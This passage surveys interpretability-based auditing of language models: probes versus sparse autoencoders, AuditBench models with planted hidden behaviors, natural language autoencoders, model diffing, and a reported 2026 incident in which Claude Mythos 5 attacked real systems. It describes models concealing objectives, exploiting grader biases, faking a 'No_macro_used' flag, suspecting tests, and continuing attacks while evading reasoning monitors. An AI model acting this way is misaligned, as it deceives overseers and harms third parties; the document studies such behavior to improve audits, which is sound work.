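Geneticists took about 15 years to get from the BCL11A association to an approved treatment, and they still disagree about how the FTO variants cause obesity. Researchers should be able to explain individual mechanisms in language models much faster, but their explanations may also go out of date much sooner because developers keep replacing the models.

Sharkey and colleagues point out that researchers can access and control models to a degree that is impossible with living things. For example, replacing "Texas" with "California" only requires running the model again. Researchers also don't need clinical trials, which accounted for part of the wait for the sickle cell treatment. AI agents could speed up the work further, since the experiments need only computers.

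But the human genome changes very little over decades, so a gene that researchers explained in 2008 still works the same way. A feature catalog describes one version of one model. Arora and colleagues note that using learned dictionaries to follow even a single model through training takes extra computation. Anthropic's work with the Jacobian lens suggests that later training changes what an auditor would find. After the training that turns a base model into an assistant, reactions such as empathy or concern about safety began to appear in the lens while the model was still reading the user's message.

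Researchers would have less work to repeat for each new model if features carried over from one model to the next. There is little direct evidence that individual features do, and even two dictionaries for the same model often contain different features. There is better evidence that whole procedures carry over. Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B both get from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and Haiku and Anthropic's 18-layer model add numbers in much the same way. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the steps of a computation stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes while the components that carried them out changed. An explanation of one model may therefore help researchers know what to look for in the next, but they will have to find the components again. So far, the evidence comes mostly from simple tasks, not from deception or long-term planning.

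Starting again takes less work with the Jacobian lens, because it needs only 1,000 prompts and uses the model's own vocabulary as labels. But the lens also illustrates how developers can, intentionally or not, train a model in ways that change what auditors see. Geneticists don't have this problem, because a genome doesn't change when someone reads it.

In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behavior without interruption also improved, though they had not trained that behavior directly, and words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing those representations largely reversed the improvement, so in this case the words reflected a real change in how the model worked. But the researchers had changed the lens readings by training only the model's statements, and another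 training process might produce the same words without better behavior. An auditor who finds "honest" in the lens would therefore have to repeat the removal test on that model before treating the word as evidence of honesty.

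## What audits have found with and without feature catalogs

A catalog of a model's features benefits auditors if it helps them find more problems in the model, even if they can't fully explain the model's mechanisms. Researchers have tested whether catalogs help in this way since 2025, mostly on models in which colleagues had planted a problem. Most of these tests involve detecting a known danger or finding an unknown one. A few involve predicting what a model will do, and hardly any involve showing that a danger is absent.

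### Detecting a known danger

An auditor who can name the danger in advance can use a simple probe instead of a catalog. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well probes and catalog latents detect harmful intent, meaning that a user is asking a chatbot for help with something harmful. They expected latents to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few latents should use only the concepts that matter. A probe can use any pattern in the activations, including accidental differences between the training examples.

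They trained the detectors on about 4,000 prompts for a chat version of Gemma 2 9B and disguised some of the harmful ones with jailbreaks. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with new jailbreaks. Both sets included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

The ordinary probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one and 0.5 is no better than guessing. No single latent could separate even the training examples. A combination of about 20 latents worked on familiar prompts but carried over less well to new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the dictionary further on chats closed only about half of the gap.

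The dictionary had lost some of the relevant information. A probe trained on its reconstructions scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations. Another possibility is that the model doesn't represent harmful intent as one concept, or as a simple combination of a few. Even a perfect dictionary might then have no entry for it, although a probe can evidently still find a useful direction.

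The dictionary did help the team find a mistake in the training data. One latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the harmful training prompts from the harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this and similar differences before the final comparison, so the dictionary contributed to the probe's success.

Other tests mostly gave similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent advantage for latents on 113 classification tasks, even when the training examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabeled. Simpler methods also found flaws in datasets about as well as latents did. Two members of DeepMind's team co-wrote the paper, so it isn't fully independent. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate evaluation by Wu and colleagues, covering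 500 concepts. Ordinary probes and asking a language model both detected the concepts better than latents did. Prompting and fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) also worked better than latents for steering.

The main exception comes from Anthropic. Smith and colleagues report that researchers there found a slight advantage for latents at detecting biological misuse when using each latent's highest value in the prompt. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that this approach doesn't consistently beat probes that also have access to the whole prompt.

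### A catalog of sensitive subjects

A catalog might still help an auditor see finer distinctions within a known danger. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) labeled 1,758 latents related to pornography, politics, violence and terrorism in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba. They trained their dictionaries on text about these subjects. To find the relevant latents, they paired each query with a rewrite that left out the sensitive concept, then looked for latents active mainly on the original.

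The number of relevant latents depended heavily on how many the dictionary could use at once. These are the results for the MLP output of one layer:

| Latents allowed per token | Reconstruction error | Safety-related latents found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The dictionary with the most accurate reconstructions had no safety-related latents, so a developer who chose by reconstruction error would have picked the worst dictionary for safety purposes.

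The labels were only moderately accurate. A language model used them to predict where each latent would be active, and its predictions had an average correlation of about 0.3 with the latent's real activity. Weng and colleagues treat anything above 0.2 as interpretable. The labeled latents show in detail how a small model divides up some sensitive subjects, but DeepMind's test suggests that an auditor who only wants to detect those subjects should try a probe first.

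### Are dictionaries better at finding the unexpected?

Peng and colleagues think sparse autoencoders have had mixed results because they are poor at detecting a concept the researcher has already chosen, such as whether a text mentions dogs, but good at discovering unknown concepts, such as those that predict which headlines people click on. For a known concept, the autoencoder's features contain less information than the original activations, and researchers have good alternatives. They have far fewer ways to list candidate concepts that nobody has specified.

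Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have named it as the answer in advance. Even an ordinary concept like surprise qualifies if nobody knew that it makes people click. DeepMind's question-mark latent fits this pattern, though simpler methods might have found the same flaw.

Supporters of catalogs would expect a clearer advantage in an audit for a hidden objective. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind at Anthropic, reported in "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives". The target was the model that recommended chocolate for soup because it had learned to exploit known biases in automated graders.

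*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the graders developers use in training. Some of the biases were harmless, but one was an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this.

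*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. This is good evidence that auditors can find an objective without being told what it is, but it isn't clear how much a catalog helps. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in the earlier audits of this model depended on access to its training data. When Anthropic later gave the task to AI agents, they succeeded with a dictionary trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without those documents.

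The successful dictionary may therefore have been little more than a complicated way to search the training data, which an auditor who has the data can do directly. In the 2026 experiments, agents with only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviors

Testing a tool on one model can't show how well it works in general. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some versions flatter every user, while others misbehave only in particular situations, for example by favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught some versions the behavior through example conversations and others through documents describing it. They then trained all of them not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger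 method.

An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always talk normally with the model and usually had one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right.

| Additional tool | Success rate across all models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Reports from automated test conversations | 30.9% |
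| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Generated openings that the model has to continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Generated prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Generated pieces of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. They use a second language model to generate varied inputs for the auditing agent, which used the same techniques poorly without this help. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

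Sparse autoencoders did help with some behaviors. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. One version of it learned this from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. In that version, the agent found the behavior in one of 16 runs by conversation alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, where it got the idea from latents for AI governance and criticism of government. But with each of two of the tools that only generate inputs, the agent found it in 15 runs.

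The agent could also miss what a dictionary revealed. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The dictionary produced a good clue, a latent for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. A better auditor might have understood the clue, so the benchmark measures the agent's skill as well as the dictionary's value.

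The agent also saw only latents that were active on 50 general prompts, which may show no sign of a behavior that appears only in policy discussions. An auditor who searched the whole catalog, or chose prompts more carefully, might do better. Taylor and colleagues ran another auditing game in 2025, in which conversation alone wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests, so auditors may still need ways to look inside a model.

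### Translating activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder examines a model's activations without a feature dictionary. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, reads an activation and writes a description of it. A second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, and the versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance. The reward doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries that Claude wrote.

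In a test on the model with the fictional Oxford study, an auditing agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) could identify the hidden objective with a natural language autoencoder and no training data. Earlier tools had not reliably made this possible. The agent typically got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned known reward model biases.

A sparse autoencoder trained on general text didn't help because it lacked a latent connecting chocolate to reward models, though it had one for chocolate in recipes. This result counts against Peng and colleagues' proposal, since the agent was looking for a concept nobody had specified. The verbalizer may have had an advantage because it started as a copy of the model under investigation and so already had that model's knowledge of the fictional study. But an auditor with access to a model's weights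 would have the same advantage in a real audit.

Anthropic also used the method before releasing real models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker long before answering. The researchers then found faulty training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language.

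During training, Claude Mythos Preview once used a macro even though its instructions forbade macros, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The descriptions portrayed this as a trick to mislead a grader. The model had written nothing about misleading a grader, so investigators' suspicion came from the descriptions rather than its written reasoning.

The descriptions can also be wrong. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. False claims like this were common, and further training didn't make them rarer. Claims about a text's general subject were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that appeared at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check claims about the text against the text itself, but they had no such source for checking a claim that the model is suspicious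 or means to deceive.

They therefore tested one kind of claim indirectly, by counting how often the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected a test. This happened in two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate also tended to fall when they made the evaluations more realistic. These results are fairly good evidence that the method detects real suspicion. However, it doesn't measure how strong the suspicion is, and on a blackmail test it detected less suspicion than the model had openly expressed.

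Investigators also can't practically describe the activation at every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, because each description takes about 500 tokens of output. They have to choose which tokens to examine, and may choose the wrong ones.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Auditors can narrow the search by examining only what training changed, an approach called model diffing. Anthropic compares it to reviewing a software update, where a programmer checks the 50 lines that changed instead of rereading a million. The approach will miss a danger that was already in the earlier version.

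OpenAI's study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) is probably the strongest case for feature dictionaries so far. It examined why a narrow flaw in training data can make a model behave badly in general. For example, after fine-tuning on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

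They started with a dictionary of 2.1 million latents and measured each latent's average activity on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning. They steered the model with the 1,000 latents whose activity had increased most, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misaligned behavior. The strongest was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Several of the other nine responded to sarcasm or satire, which few auditors would have thought to look for.

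The toxic persona latent also gave an earlier warning than OpenAI's misalignment tests. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the model still scored 0% on the tests. The tests detected a problem only when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other tests found that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

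This is evidence that a catalog can help predict how a model will behave, which most of the other studies don't test. However, Wang and colleagues call their case relatively easy because they already knew about the bad behavior and could reproduce it, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. They also repeated the first step with only the fine-tuning data, as an auditor who didn't know what to test for might have to. The toxic persona latent and three sarcastic ones were still among the 100 latents that stood out most. But they don't know how such an auditor would then work out which of those 100 cause bad behavior.

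Anthropic tracked features across training when it audited Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the audit as the company's first to include interpretability tools. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features related to artificial or test-like situations became more prominent during training. These features were active when Sonnet read a series of emails designed to trick it into blackmail.

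The features revealed a problem with the tests, though Sonnet had also said openly that it suspected it was being tested in some of them. When Lindsey's team then suppressed this awareness, a sparse autoencoder had no advantage over a simpler direction. Peng and colleagues would expect both results. The problem has continued in later models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 says that the model seems largely able to distinguish tests from real use in its internal representations, though with only modest effects on its behavior so far.

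Model diffing doesn't always need a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Julian Minder and colleagues worked out what subject a model had been fine-tuned on from simple comparisons of activations. An AI agent given these comparisons identified the subject much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. Shone and Dunlap's neuron-based audits also avoid training a dictionary.

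However, OpenAI's experiments and the benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues both relied on narrow fine-tuning, which may leave unusually clear traces. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that models with planted behaviors could be easier to audit than models whose problems emerged gradually in ordinary training.

### The 2026 cybersecurity incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of problems that nobody had planted. In four cases, Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

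Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took this at face value, then concluded that the model had been biased toward interpretations of the evidence that let it continue. Most of the support for this conclusion came from rerunning parts of the transcript. When investigators made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged more risk of harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw each piece of evidence without the earlier conversation were much more likely to recognize that the systems were real.

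Interpretability added a little support. Anthropic says its analyses "weakly suggested" that some of Mythos 5's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state warranted. It reports similarly weak evidence that an unreleased research model, involved in another of the incidents, had rationalized what it saw so it could continue its task.

The case also shows why investigators want better internal evidence. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the systems as simulated. A reliable internal sign that the model suspected the systems were real would have helped, but the analyses were too weak to provide one.

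Anthropic's pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. The company had never tested the model on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. A feature catalog might not have helped much, because auditors can observe only the activations their test scenarios produce. They would have needed either a similar scenario or an explanation of the model's reasoning good enough to predict what it would do in one.

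### Has any audit shown that a danger is absent?

None of these studies used a feature catalog to show that a model lacks a dangerous property. The benchmark results show why that would be difficult. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behavior like those in AuditBench. The best tool finds such behaviors 58% of the time. Even if it never raised a false alarm, an audit that found nothing would lower the probability only to about 30%. On the hardest models, where the average success rate was 22%, the probability would fall only to about 44%. The real probabilities could be higher, because all 56 models had a planted behavior, so the benchmark could not measure how often the agent would report a hidden behavior in a harmless model.

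Treutlein and colleagues came closer to supporting a claim that a danger is absent. Without a feature catalog, their auditors caught all three models that Anthropic had trained as open saboteurs. But a method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would catch all three about 5% of the time. Showing that the miss rate is low would take many more planted cases, and those cases would have to resemble the dangers that auditors expect in real models.

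Anthropic used interpretability methods to suppress Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, then repeated the tests. The model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, according to Transformer. This makes it less likely that the model was hiding much worse behavior, at least in the situations Anthropic tested. The experiment changed only one internal property, so it didn't require a complete list of features.

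After its first search missed one of the four cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The scan covered a finite record of past behavior, so it can't rule out similar behavior in situations the models have not yet encountered.
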